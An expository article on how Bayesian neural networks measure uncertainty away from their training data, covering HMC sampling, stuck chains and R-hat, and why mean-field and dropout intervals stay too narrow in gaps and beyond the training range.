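# Epistemic uncertainty far from the training data in Bayesian neural networks

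## What a sampled neural network's intervals measure

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary trained network has one fixed value for each weight. Its prediction is an average over many settings of the weights, and the spread of the predictions from those settings is used to measure how much the training data leave undetermined. People most want this measure at out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind, or from a region, that the training data lack. *From ANN to BNN* (2025), a paper on emulators of a radio signal from the early universe, states the usual expectation that a Bayesian network gives a large uncertainty at such inputs, where an ordinary network would make wrong predictions with high confidence. Some experiments have supported this expectation and others have contradicted it. Understanding why requires knowing what the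 uncertainty consists of and how it is computed.

The distribution over weights comes from Bayes' rule. Write $w$ for the full list of weights and $f(x)$ for the network's output at input $x$. The prior $p(w)$ is a distribution that the modeller picks before training, very often a Gaussian around zero for every weight. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability of the training data $D$ if $w$ were the right weights. In regression with Gaussian noise, it falls as the squared distance between the outputs and the training targets grows. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior:

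$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, and for most networks nobody can compute it. Practitioners therefore draw $S$ weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_S$ from the posterior by other means and average their predictions for a new observation $y$, which gives the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w_s)$$

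### Credible intervals and predictive intervals

The variance of this average has two parts.

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\sigma_w^2(x)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w\big[f_w(x)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $\sigma_w^2(x)$ is the noise variance that the network with weights $w$ assigns to observations at $x$. Its average over the posterior is the aleatoric uncertainty, the noise that would remain even if someone knew the function exactly. The other term, the variance of the $S$ sampled networks' outputs at the same input, is the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) applied this split to Bayesian neural networks and noted that more data can reduce only the epistemic part. Many experiments fix the noise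 at a constant value. Any change in the total variance between inputs then comes from the epistemic term, as *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) points out.

The split gives two intervals. A 95% credible interval holds 95% of the posterior for $f(x)$ and leaves out the noise. A 95% predictive interval is a range for a new observation $y$, so it includes the noise. Suppose that at some input the standard deviation is 0.3 for the sampled functions and 0.4 for the noise. The total standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$, so the credible interval extends about 0.59 to either side of the mean and the predictive interval about 0.98.

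The difference matters when somebody checks the intervals. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside intervals of a stated level, and intervals are overconfident when their coverage is below that level. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) observes that predictive intervals are easier to check, because observations are available and the true function usually isn't. But noise can hide a bad credible interval. Suppose a faulty sampler in the example gives a spread of 0.1 where the correct one is 0.3. The predictive interval would still contain about 89% of new observations, which looks like a mild fault, while the credible interval would contain the true function only about 49% of the time.

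### Why the samples should disagree away from the data

The training data affect the posterior only through the likelihood, which depends on the network's outputs only at the training inputs. Two weight vectors that give the same outputs there have the same likelihood, however much their outputs differ elsewhere, so any difference in their posterior density comes from the prior.

Suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a hidden unit outputs $\max(0,\,x-5)$. The unit outputs zero at every training input, so its outgoing weight $v$ has no effect on the fit, and the posterior for $v$ is the same as its prior. At $x=8$, the unit adds $3v$ to the prediction. If the prior standard deviation of $v$ is 1, the unit contributes nothing to the spread inside the data and a standard deviation of 3 at $x=8$. Whether the spread keeps growing further out depends on the activation function,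 the fixed curve that each hidden unit applies to its input. The same reasoning applies to a gap between training inputs, except that the data constrain the functions on both sides of a gap but on only one side in extrapolation, beyond the range of the data.

There is a good argument that the interval should widen, but it can still be far too narrow to contain the truth. A straight-line model shows this. Let the true function be $x^2$, with 100 training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1. The best line is close to $x-1/6$. With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of the line's height is 0.01 in the middle of the data and about 0.33 at $x=10$. The credible interval at $x=10$ runs from roughly 9.2 to 10.5, but the true value is 100. The interval misses it because every sampled function is a line, so the spread among the samples doesn't account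 for the curvature of the true function.

In this example the posterior spread is also proportional to the assumed noise, so a modeller who sets the noise to 0.05 halves the width of the credible interval at every input, including those far from the training data.

*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) states that disagreement among sampled models is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified. If we repeatedly draw a function from the prior, generate data from it with the assumed noise, and compute the exact 95% credible interval at some input, the intervals will contain the function's value in 95% of the repetitions, whether the input is near the data or far from them. But a real problem has only one true function, and the prior may give functions like it little or no probability. Haußmann and colleagues stress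 that credible intervals have no general guarantee of coverage for a single fixed function.

### How a chain moves through the posterior

All of this assumed correct samples from the posterior. The standard way to get them is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The algorithm starts at some weight vector and repeatedly proposes a random move to another, which it accepts or rejects. The resulting sequence of weight vectors is called a chain. The acceptance rule uses only ratios of posterior densities, so the unknown $p(D)$ cancels. In the long run, the chain spends time in each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. Early samples still depend on the starting point, so users discard them as burn-in.

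Researchers usually treat Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) as the reference sampling method for neural networks. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2011) compares it to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface. The height of the surface is minus the logarithm of the posterior density, so probable weights lie in the valleys.

1. Give the puck a random push, by drawing a momentum for every weight from a Gaussian.
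2. Let it slide for a number of small time steps. The slope of the surface changes the momentum, and the momentum changes the weights.
3. Compare the total energy $H$, height plus energy of motion, at the start and the end. Accept the end point with probability $\min(1,\exp(H_{\text{start}}-H_{\text{end}}))$. Otherwise stay put and count the old weights again.

If the puck's motion were simulated exactly, its energy would stay constant and every end point would be accepted. The finite time steps introduce a small error in the energy, which in one of Neal's examples is 0.41 and gives an acceptance probability of 0.66. The puck travels farther than a sampler that takes small steps in random directions. Because it keeps its direction, the distance it covers in $n$ steps is roughly proportional to $n$ rather than $\sqrt{n}$.

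The user has to choose the size and number of the time steps. The number is hard to choose because the chain wanders if there are too few steps, and the path loops back to where it began if there are too many. Hoffman and Gelman (2011), in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, removed the need to choose the number. Their sampler, NUTS, extends the path forwards and backwards in time, doubling its length at each stage, until the path starts to turn back on itself. It then picks the next sample from the points along the path.

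Neither sampler solves the problem of separate valleys, or modes, which are regions of high posterior density. A chain mixes well if it moves freely through the whole posterior, but the puck can't climb higher than its total energy allows, so a ridge of improbable weights between two modes will turn it back unless the random push is very large. According to Neal, standard HMC has as much difficulty here as simpler samplers that move locally. Approximations that need less computation don't solve the problem either, since the default ones understate the uncertainty of a posterior with several modes, according to Yao (2020) in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*. Neural networks have many modes. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, think sampling is ready to replace its rivals, but they still name sufficient exploration of the posterior as one of two core problems for the field.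 Some modes are harmless, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same, as Rügamer (2026) explains in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Modes cause trouble when their predictions agree on the training data but differ elsewhere.

### Two modes and a stuck chain

Suppose two modes fit the training data equally well and each holds half of the posterior. At an input $x_*$ far from the data, $f(x_*)$ has a mean of −2 in one mode and +2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each. The full posterior variance at $x_*$ is then $0.3^2+2^2=4.09$, a standard deviation of about 2.02.

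A chain that starts in the +2 mode and never leaves it yields samples with a standard deviation of 0.3 and a 95% interval from about 1.41 to 2.59. That interval contains 95% of one mode and essentially none of the other, so it covers 47.5% of the true posterior. A correct 95% interval with equal tails would run from −2.49 to 2.49, although most of that range lies between the modes and has almost no probability. The chain's interval would be overconfident even if the model, the prior and the noise were all right.

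If the prediction were the only weight, the midpoint between the modes would lie about 21.5 units of log density below either peak. To cross it from one of the peaks, the chain would need a momentum that a Gaussian draw supplies about once in 19 billion iterations. This figure is only an illustration, because real networks have many weights and the chain may be able to go around the low-density region. Still, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on networks of practical size and considered a single chain "extremely unlikely to jump between isolated modes".

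The usual safeguard is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them with a statistic called R-hat. Let $\psi_{mn}$ be the quantity of interest, here $f(x_*)$, at draw $n$ of chain $m$, with $M$ chains of $N$ draws each. Write $\bar\psi_m$ for the mean of chain $m$, $s_m^2$ for its variance and $\bar\psi$ for the overall mean. Then

$$W=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}s_m^2,\qquad \frac{B}{N}=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m}(\bar\psi_m-\bar\psi)^2,\qquad \hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+\frac{B}{N}}{W}}$$

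$W$ is the variance within chains, and $B/N$ is the variance of the chain means. If the chains agree, $B/N$ is tiny and $\hat R$ is close to 1. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) recommend at least four chains and a threshold of 1.01. They also split each chain in half before applying the formula, to catch drift within a chain; the numbers below were computed without this step. Izmailov and colleagues use a variant without the square root, so their values are higher for the same disagreement.

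Suppose we run two long chains on the example. If they land in different modes, their means are −2 and +2, $W$ is 0.09 and $B/N$ is 8. R-hat is then $\sqrt{8.09/0.09}\approx 9.5$, which clearly shows that the chains disagree. If both land in the same mode, their means agree, $B/N$ is nearly zero and R-hat is close to 1. This happens half the time when random starts are equally likely to reach either mode. The numerator of the formula estimates the posterior variance, and it is 8.09 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. These average to the correct value, 4.09, but a single run of the experiment gives one of the two wrong values.

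Running more chains makes it less likely that they all land in the same mode. If each chain is equally likely to land in either of two modes, the probability is 1/8 for four chains and 1/128 for eight. But if each chain has a 90% chance of landing in one particular mode, four chains all land in the same mode about 66% of the time, even when the posterior gives both modes equal weight. In a test with two modes, *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018) started five chains in the same one. After 4,100 steps, the chains passed an improved version of R-hat with a much stricter threshold than usual, though none had found the other mode. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) warns that any check that relies only on the samples can fail in this way. *The MCMC convergence graph* (Gu, Lakatos and Hamis, 2026) notes that agreement among all chains is consistent both with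 full exploration and with exploration of a single mode.

R-hat also depends on the quantity it is computed from. Both modes in the example fit the training data, so at a training input the two chains give nearly the same predictions, and R-hat is close to 1 even with one chain in each mode. The value of 9.5 appears only at $x_*$. R-hat for individual weights can instead be too high, because two chains that differ only by a swap of hidden units have different weights but give identical predictions. For an interval far from the data, the relevant R-hat is the one computed from predictions at that input.

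## Regression with gaps in the data: samplers that widen

A regression with a single input is easy to check by eye, because the uncertainty interval and the true function fit on one plot. Izmailov and colleagues used one to test whether separate HMC chains agree away from the data. They placed 40 evenly spaced training inputs in each of the intervals [−10, −6], [6, 10] and [14, 18], leaving gaps 12 and 4 units wide. The true function was a network with random weights, and they added noise with standard deviation 0.02 to its outputs. The network had three hidden layers of 100 units and received both $x$ and $x^2$ as inputs, which enlarges the class of functions it can represent.

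They then ran two HMC chains on a network of the same shape. Each slide of the puck lasted $\pi/2$ times the prior standard deviation in simulated time. If the posterior were a Gaussian as wide as the prior in every direction, a slide of this length would make each sample independent of the one before. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and time steps of 0.00001, one slide takes 15,708 steps. Each chain made 100 slides, and the researchers kept its last 70 accepted samples.

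The two chains gave almost identical bands, narrow at the data and wide away from them. In both, the true function stayed within three standard deviations of the mean.

This test favours the model because the true function's weights were drawn from the prior, a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, and the assumed noise was the true noise. Under these conditions exact credible intervals have the right coverage on average over repeated draws, so the result is mainly evidence that the sampler worked. It also comes from a single draw, and three standard deviations is a wide band, covering 99.7% of a Gaussian. The agreement between the chains is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because both started close together near zero, from weights with a standard deviation of 0.005, a twentieth of the prior's.

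### When the worse interval gets the better score

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, used true functions that did not come from a network. They compared HMC with eight approximate inference methods and two non-Bayesian ones on two regression and two classification tasks. The approximate methods included two stochastic-gradient samplers, SGLD and SGHMC, and mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight an independent Gaussian and adjusts the means and variances to bring the joint distribution as close as possible to the posterior. The non-Bayesian methods were an ensemble of separately trained networks and dropout, which switches hidden units off at random and treats the variation in the output as uncertainty.

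In the regressions, every method used a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, which output $\max(0,a)$ for an input $a$. The prior on each weight was a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the researchers gave every method the true noise level. They ran HMC for 50,000 iterations of 100 steps each and discarded the first 40,000 iterations. They checked convergence using plots and autocorrelations of the weights. These checks would not reveal a mode that the chain never visited.

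The first true function was $0.1x^3$, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and 80 training inputs in [−4, −1] and [1, 4]. HMC's band widened in the gap because the prior on the network's output is wide there, with a standard deviation of about 5 at $x=0$. The true function stays within 0.1 of zero throughout the gap, and Yao and colleagues chose this mismatch deliberately. The second function was $-(1+x)\sin(1.2x)$, with noise of standard deviation 0.2, 80 training inputs in [−6, −2] and [2, 6], and only two more in between. For this function, they intended the prior to suit the data.

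The table gives results for six of the eleven methods, averaged over test inputs from both the gap and the data regions. Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability density that a method assigns to the test values, so higher is better. Coverage and width refer to 95% predictive intervals.

| Method | Cubic: log-likelihood | Cubic: coverage | Cubic: width | Sine: log-likelihood | Sine: coverage | Sine: width |
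|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | −0.42 | 100% | 3.09 | −1.40 | 86% | 1.79 |
| Mean-field variational inference | −0.45 | 100% | 3.24 | −41.12 | 46% | 1.67 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | −0.25 | 100% | 2.01 | −106.78 | 32% | 0.81 |
| Ensemble | −0.27 | 100% | 2.12 | −6.65 | 84% | 1.50 |
| SGLD | −0.28 | 100% | 2.06 | −3.60 | 75% | 1.37 |
| SGHMC | −0.53 | 100% | 3.71 | −1.27 | 86% | 2.62 |

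On the cubic, probabilistic backpropagation, a fast approximation that also treats the weights as independent, beat HMC on log-likelihood and had a smaller test error, 0.12 against 0.18. Yet it had almost no epistemic uncertainty. Its intervals averaged 2.01 wide, and noise alone gives a width of 1.96. The cubic is nearly flat in the gap, so a smooth curve between the two clusters happens to be right there, and any extra width only lowers the density at the true value. If a test value falls exactly on the predicted mean, its log density is −0.23 with the noise alone and −1.03 with an additional posterior spread of 1. Coverage couldn't separate the methods because their typical errors were between 0.12 and 0.29, while the noise alone extends each interval by 0.98 to either side.

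On the sine function, a smooth guess across the gap was wrong, and the same method's log-likelihood fell to −106.78. Yao and colleagues found that every method except the ensemble and SGHMC underestimated the uncertainty where data were sparse. They call HMC's predictions calibrated, but its coverage of 86% seems too low for that. The sparse middle region holds a third of the test inputs, so if all of the misses lay there, coverage in that region was about 58%. HMC's band widened, but it may not have widened enough, even with the correct noise and a prior chosen to suit the problem.

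Yao and colleagues conclude that error, log-likelihood and coverage do not separate the quality of the model from the quality of the inference. If the function happens to be simple, a narrow interval may score well and a wide one badly, even when the wide one follows correctly from the prior. To find out whether a method computes the posterior properly, one has to compare its result with the posterior itself.

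### Why independent weights leave the gap too narrow

Part of the failure can be proved for mean-field variational inference and dropout. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) explains the cause with a network of two hidden units, but one unit is enough to show the idea. Let $f(x)=w\max(0,x-c)$, and suppose many observations fix $f(-1)=0$ and $f(1)=1$. The kink $c$ can still lie anywhere between −1 and 1, provided that $w=1/(1-c)$. With $c=0.5$ and $w=2$, $f(0)$ is 0, while with $c=-0.5$ and $w=2/3$, it is 1/3. Posterior samples that agree at the data therefore disagree in the gap.

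A mean-field approximation draws $w$ and $c$ independently, so it sometimes combines $c=-0.5$ with $w=2$, which gives 3 at $x=1$ instead of 1. Avoiding such misfits requires keeping the weights nearly constant, which also removes the disagreement in the gap.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a general version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Take a single input and two points $p<0<q$, and let $r$ be any point closer to zero than both of them. If all of the weights and biases have independent Gaussian distributions, then

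$$\operatorname{Var}[f(r)]\le \operatorname{Var}[f(p)]+\operatorname{Var}[f(q)].$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at the inner edge of each of two clusters equally far from zero, it can't exceed about 0.14 anywhere between them. With several inputs, the bound holds on a line segment from $p$ to $q$ that passes through the origin or crosses a plane $x_d=0$ at a right angle. It covers the points on that segment that are closer to the origin, or to the plane, than both $p$ and $q$ are. The result is stricter for dropout that isn't applied to the inputs. The variance is then a convex function of the input, so between two points it never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. Both results apply to every distribution of the given form, so a better optimiser or a different prior can't remove these limits.

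The proof splits the variance according to the first-layer parameters $\theta$:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(x)\mid\theta)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid\theta]\big).$$

Once $\theta$ is fixed, each hidden unit receives a linear function $a_i(x)$ of the input. The output weights $w_i$ and the output bias $b$ are independent, so their variances simply add:

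$$\operatorname{Var}(f(x)\mid\theta)=\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(w_i)\,\max(0,a_i(x))^2+\operatorname{Var}(b).$$

Each squared term is zero on one side of a kink and a parabola on the other, which makes it convex. Sums and averages of convex functions are also convex, so this part of the variance can't rise between two points where it is low. In dropout the first layer isn't random, so the other part is zero and the proof is complete. In the mean-field case the other part isn't convex, and Foong, Burt and colleagues prove a weaker bound for it. That weaker bound is why the theorem needs the sum of two variances and the conditions about the origin.

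The argument does not apply to the exact posterior, because its output weights can be correlated. Correlation adds terms of the form $2\operatorname{Cov}(w_i,w_j)\max(0,a_i)\max(0,a_j)$ to the variance. When these terms are negative, they can cancel the variance at the data and leave it large in between. Foong, Li and colleagues checked this by fixing the first layer of a trained network and treating only the output weights as random. The variance was convex when the output weights were independent, but it rose in the gap under their exact posterior, which includes the correlations.

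Modeling the correlations between pairs of weights may still not be enough to match HMC's predictions when all of the network's weights are random. On the cubic regression, Yao and colleagues fitted a Gaussian with all pairwise correlations to the HMC samples, and its predictions differed greatly from HMC's.

### HMC and infinitely wide networks on the same data

A narrow interval in a gap isn't always a mistake, because the exact posterior of a straight-line model also has a convex variance. To attribute the narrow intervals to the approximation, Foong, Burt and colleagues had to show that the exact posterior of these networks widens in the gap. They showed this by experiment rather than by proof.

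They used two references: NUTS, with 250,000 samples after 10,000 warm-up steps, and a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. If each weight's prior variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its layer, the network's prior and posterior approach a Gaussian process as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. Matrix algebra then gives the limiting posterior without sampling.

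The training data formed two clusters in a plane, centred on (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the network had 50 hidden units. The posteriors from NUTS and the Gaussian process were "almost indistinguishable", and both were much wider near the origin than at the data. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident between the clusters as at them. The agreement between NUTS and the Gaussian process is stronger evidence than agreement between two chains, because a Gaussian process has no chain that could get stuck. However, the comparison depends on a network with 50 hidden units being close enough to an infinitely wide one.

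Foong, Li and colleagues had found the same contrast on noisy observations of a sine wave with one gap, using 50 tanh units (smooth, S-shaped ones). Their HMC paths had only 5 to 10 steps each, compared with 15,708 in the regression of Izmailov and colleagues. But a chain that explores too little usually understates the spread, so the short paths are unlikely to explain the wide band.

### Deeper networks and other cases outside the theorem

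The bound on mean-field inference no longer holds once the network has a second hidden layer. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved that such networks, with independent Gaussian weights, can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function on a bounded region. Their construction gives the weights of the first two layers almost no variance. One unit in the second hidden layer then determines the mean. Another outputs the desired standard deviation at each input, and its outgoing weight has mean 0 and variance 1.

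Training may not find such a solution even if it exists. To measure the error, the researchers divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by the approximation's at 300 points along the line through both clusters. With one or two hidden layers, HMC stayed close to the correct ratio of 1. They did not run it on deeper networks, where convergence was hard to ensure, and even the two-layer case took a million samples. Mean-field inference and dropout were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters and somewhat too uncertain at them. Adding layers, up to ten, didn't help. In another test, with two hidden layers, the researchers first fitted the approximation to a correct posterior that widened in the gap, then gradually switched to the usual training objective. The extra width in the gap vanished, so the failure is at least partly due to the objective.

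*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) is less pessimistic about depth. In its experiment, the uncertainty of a mean-field network with three hidden layers of 100 units clearly grows in a gap, though less than under HMC, and the paper treats the theorem for deeper networks as a promising result. That experiment tuned the balance between prior and data using "temperatures" from 0.1 to 100, whereas Foong, Burt and colleagues kept the ordinary posterior as their target. Tuning the temperature may well give more useful intervals, but they no longer approximate the same posterior.

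The theorem for independent Gaussian weights also doesn't apply to a gap entirely on one side of zero, such as the one between 10 and 14 in the regression of Izmailov and colleagues. It doesn't limit the variance beyond the range of the data either. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), the epistemic interval of a variational network was 1.9 times as wide outside the training range as inside it. A method that passes an extrapolation test can therefore still be badly overconfident in a gap.

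### Gaps in real data

The usual benchmarks don't reveal the problem because their test points are a random sample of the whole dataset. Foong, Li and colleagues sorted nine public regression datasets by one input at a time and held out the middle third for testing. On the naval dataset, which covers ship propulsion, the average log-likelihood of a one-layer mean-field ReLU network fell from 6.04 on random splits to −1,962 on the gap splits. A single trained network with no weight uncertainty did better, at −886. A correlated Gaussian approximation, fitted around one trained tanh network and combined with a linearised output, scored −15.7. The energy dataset showed a similar but milder collapse. On the power, protein and wine datasets, a single trained network was competitive with the Bayesian methods even on the gap splits, presumably because its predictions in the gap were still good.

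Bad intervals do more harm when they are used to choose which data to collect. Foong, Burt and colleagues began with five labelled points from the naval dataset and added 50 more, each time choosing the point with the largest predictive variance. With a Gaussian process for the one-layer network, the test error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 when the points were chosen at random. With mean-field inference, it was 0.94, compared with 0.15 at random. Always predicting the average gives an error of about 1. The points chosen using mean-field inference missed many of the clusters, including all of those nearest the centre of the data. The experiment did not include HMC because waiting for a chain to converge after each new point would have taken too long.

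### HMC as the reference, and later replications

Yao and colleagues note that researchers often treated HMC's posterior as the ground truth even before these experiments. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still calls the full-batch runs of Izmailov and colleagues, which also include image classifiers, a "gold-standard reference posterior". But HMC is a reference only for the posterior, and a correct posterior may still miss the truth. The next section describes an HMC experiment with almost no coverage beyond the training range.

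The gap result has held up in newer work. In *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025) fitted 20 points from a sum of two sine waves, with a gap between −0.2 and 0.2. They used a network with two hidden layers of ten tanh units (141 parameters) and ran ten HMC chains of 10,000 samples each. Compared with HMC, mean-field inference gave too much uncertainty at the data and too little both in the gap and just beyond the outermost points. The theorem for one-layer ReLU networks doesn't apply to this network, but the error has the same form.

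Another experiment by Thiagarajan and colleagues shows that a gap alone doesn't produce a wide interval. They kept the same gap but used a network of two sine units, whose six parameters match the form of the true function. With noise of only 0.001, the 20 points determined all six parameters so well that HMC's posterior standard deviations were below 0.008. Whatever the correlations between the parameters, the function's standard deviation can then be at most about 0.01 anywhere in the gap. They found mean-field inference too wide in this experiment.

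*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) points out that epistemic uncertainty depends on which parameter settings remain plausible, not on distance from the data alone. For example, a linear classifier can't be very uncertain at an input far from its decision boundary, however far that input is from the training data. The paper therefore tests its low-compute estimate against the variance from HMC on small problems, rather than by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs.

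## Regression beyond the training range: a sampler that becomes overconfident

*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) gives an example in which HMC's 95% intervals missed almost every point outside the training range, although one would expect intervals to widen there at least as readily as in a gap. In the same example, mean-field variational inference, the method that failed in the gaps, had better coverage overall.

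The target function was $x^2\sin(10x)$, a wave whose height grows with $x$. Inputs were drawn uniformly from [0, 2], with 500 noisy points for training and 100 for testing. Some networks had one hidden layer of 20, 200, 1,000 or 2,000 units, and others had one to six hidden layers of 20 units each. The activation function was either ReLU or the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The experiment compared NUTS with mean-field inference on every network. It also tested two priors on the weights: a Gaussian and a Student-t distribution, whose heavier tails allow an occasional large weight. The choice of prior made no systematic difference.

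### Results inside the training range

With one hidden layer, HMC had a lower error than mean-field inference at every width, with both sigmoid and ReLU units. But its credible intervals for the true function were too narrow, and the mean-field intervals were better in every comparison except one (2,000 sigmoid units with Student-t priors). Across all methods and widths, coverage of the nominal 95% credible intervals ranged from roughly 20% to 90%. ReLU units did better than sigmoid units in the wider networks.

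Extra layers mostly improved both the error and the coverage of mean-field inference, although quality dropped sharply in some of the five-layer networks. Adding layers made HMC's results worse with ReLU units and didn't improve them with sigmoid units. The differences in error were modest, since every method stayed between about 0.06 and 0.2 at every depth.

HMC was also far slower than the mean-field approximation, with one run on the 20-unit ReLU network taking as long as 35 mean-field fits. Going from one hidden layer to six multiplied HMC's run time by more than 15 with ReLU units and by more than 30 with sigmoid units. For the wide networks, Sheinkman and Wade estimated that a variational approximation that models all correlations between weights would take at least a hundred times as long as HMC.

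Mean-field inference may have achieved good coverage without coming closer to the posterior. Overestimating uncertainty also raises coverage, and mean-field inference often did that at the data in the earlier gap experiments. HMC's low coverage is more puzzling, because a problem with 500 points and a single input variable should be easy.

### Results outside the training range

To test extrapolation, Sheinkman and Wade trained on the 370 of the 500 training points with inputs in [−1.7, 1.7] and tested on the other 130, with inputs in [−2.8, −1.7) or (1.7, 1.9]. These limits refer to rescaled inputs and match a training range of about 0.46 to 1.92 on the original scale. That range holds 73% of a uniform sample on [0, 2], close to 370 out of 500, and standardising the inputs in it by their own mean and standard deviation gives almost exactly the stated limits. With this split, about 85% of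 the test points lie on the left, where the target stays within about 0.2 of zero. The rest lie in a narrow strip on the right, where the target climbs from about 1.3 to 3.7.

Always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.0 on these test points. Sheinkman's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), repeats the experiments with slightly different weight priors. It reports errors of roughly 0.2 to 1.2 for HMC and 0.6 to 1.4 for mean-field inference, depending on the width and the type of unit. HMC with ReLU units had the lowest error. A fit's error can only be far below 1.0 if the fit follows the climb on the right, and the 200-unit ReLU networks predicted accurately there with both methods.

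The coverage of HMC's intervals, however, fell almost to zero. With 200 ReLU units, neither HMC nor mean-field inference showed any of the expected increase in uncertainty. Sheinkman contrasts this with the one-layer network of Foong, Burt and colleagues, where HMC's uncertainty grew away from the data. As the width increased, mean-field inference with ReLU units did better than the other combinations. Deeper mean-field ReLU networks became almost as accurate as HMC outside the training range, with better intervals and a much shorter run time.

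### Wide intervals from a network that has learned nothing

Coverage alone can mislead, as the mean-field networks with sigmoid units show. At 1,000 and 2,000 units, they no longer fit the data, even inside the training range, and their predictions fell back to the prior. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.2 inside the range, and the worst error in the thesis's width experiment is close to that.

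Such a network can still score well on coverage. Under the prior of Sheinkman and Wade, the output of a one-layer sigmoid network has a standard deviation of at least 1.1 at every input, so its 95% credible interval extends at least 2.2 to either side of zero. That interval contains the target throughout the left-hand test region, so a network that ignored its training data would cover at least about 85% of the test points. HMC learned the function well inside the training range but covered almost none of the test points.

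*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) explains the collapse by proving that the predictions of the best mean-field Gaussian approximation converge to those of the prior as the width goes to infinity. The theorem covers activation functions that are odd, meaning that $\phi(-a)=-\phi(a)$, or odd apart from a constant, like the sigmoid. The idea is easiest to see with one hidden layer of $D$ units and the Gaussian prior of Sheinkman and Wade, which has variance 1/4 for the first-layer weights and the biases, and $4/D$ for the output weights.

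1. Variational inference maximises the expected log-likelihood minus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the approximation from the prior. The prior itself has a penalty of zero. The best approximation therefore can't have a penalty larger than the most it could gain in fit, and for a fixed noise level this limit $C$ doesn't grow with the width.
2. Because the weights are independent, the mean prediction is the mean output bias plus $\sum_i m_i\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(a_i)]$, where $m_i$ is the mean of the $i$-th output weight and $a_i$ is the input to the $i$-th unit.
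3. Moving an output weight's mean from 0 to $m_i$ adds $m_i^2D/8$ to the penalty, so $\sum_i m_i^2$ can be at most $8C/D$.
4. For an odd function, $\mathbb{E}[\phi(a_i)]$ is zero until the means of the first-layer parameters move too, and that also adds to the penalty. If the slope of $\phi$ never exceeds 1, the sum of the squares of these expectations is at most $C(1+x^2)/2$.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combines these limits. Since the two layers share one budget $C$, the part of the mean that varies with $x$ is at most

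$$C\sqrt{\frac{1+x^2}{D}},$$

which goes to zero as $D$ grows. The sigmoid equals 1/2 plus an odd function, and the 1/2 can only shift the mean by the same amount at all inputs. Exact inference escapes the argument because it doesn't treat the weights as independent: many tiny, coordinated changes can add up to a good fit.

The bound is far too loose to guarantee a collapse at 2,000 units. With noise of 0.25 and 500 points, $C$ is in the thousands, so almost any mean function would satisfy the bound. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* tests much wider networks, including single-layer networks of 4,096,000 units. Sheinkman and Wade's networks collapsed at a much smaller width than the bound requires, and the optimiser may have contributed.

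ReLU units only partly avoid this problem. Their average output under the prior is positive and proportional to $\sqrt{1+x^2}$, so the mean can follow this one curve if all the output weights shift together. The same argument as before shows that every other shape disappears in the limit. A wide enough one-layer mean-field ReLU network would therefore also fail to fit a wave, although 2,000 units were apparently too few for this to happen.

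### Were the chains stuck?

Sheinkman and Wade suggest that HMC's narrow intervals "could be a result of poor mixing of the chain". This is reasonable, since the stuck chain in the earlier two-mode example also produced a narrow interval. But their results don't test it directly, and they report neither R-hat nor the number of chains behind each result. According to the thesis, every network had 1,000 warm-up steps, followed by 1,000 samples for 20 units and 2,000 for the wider networks. These runs are short compared with the 250,000 samples of Foong, Burt and colleagues.

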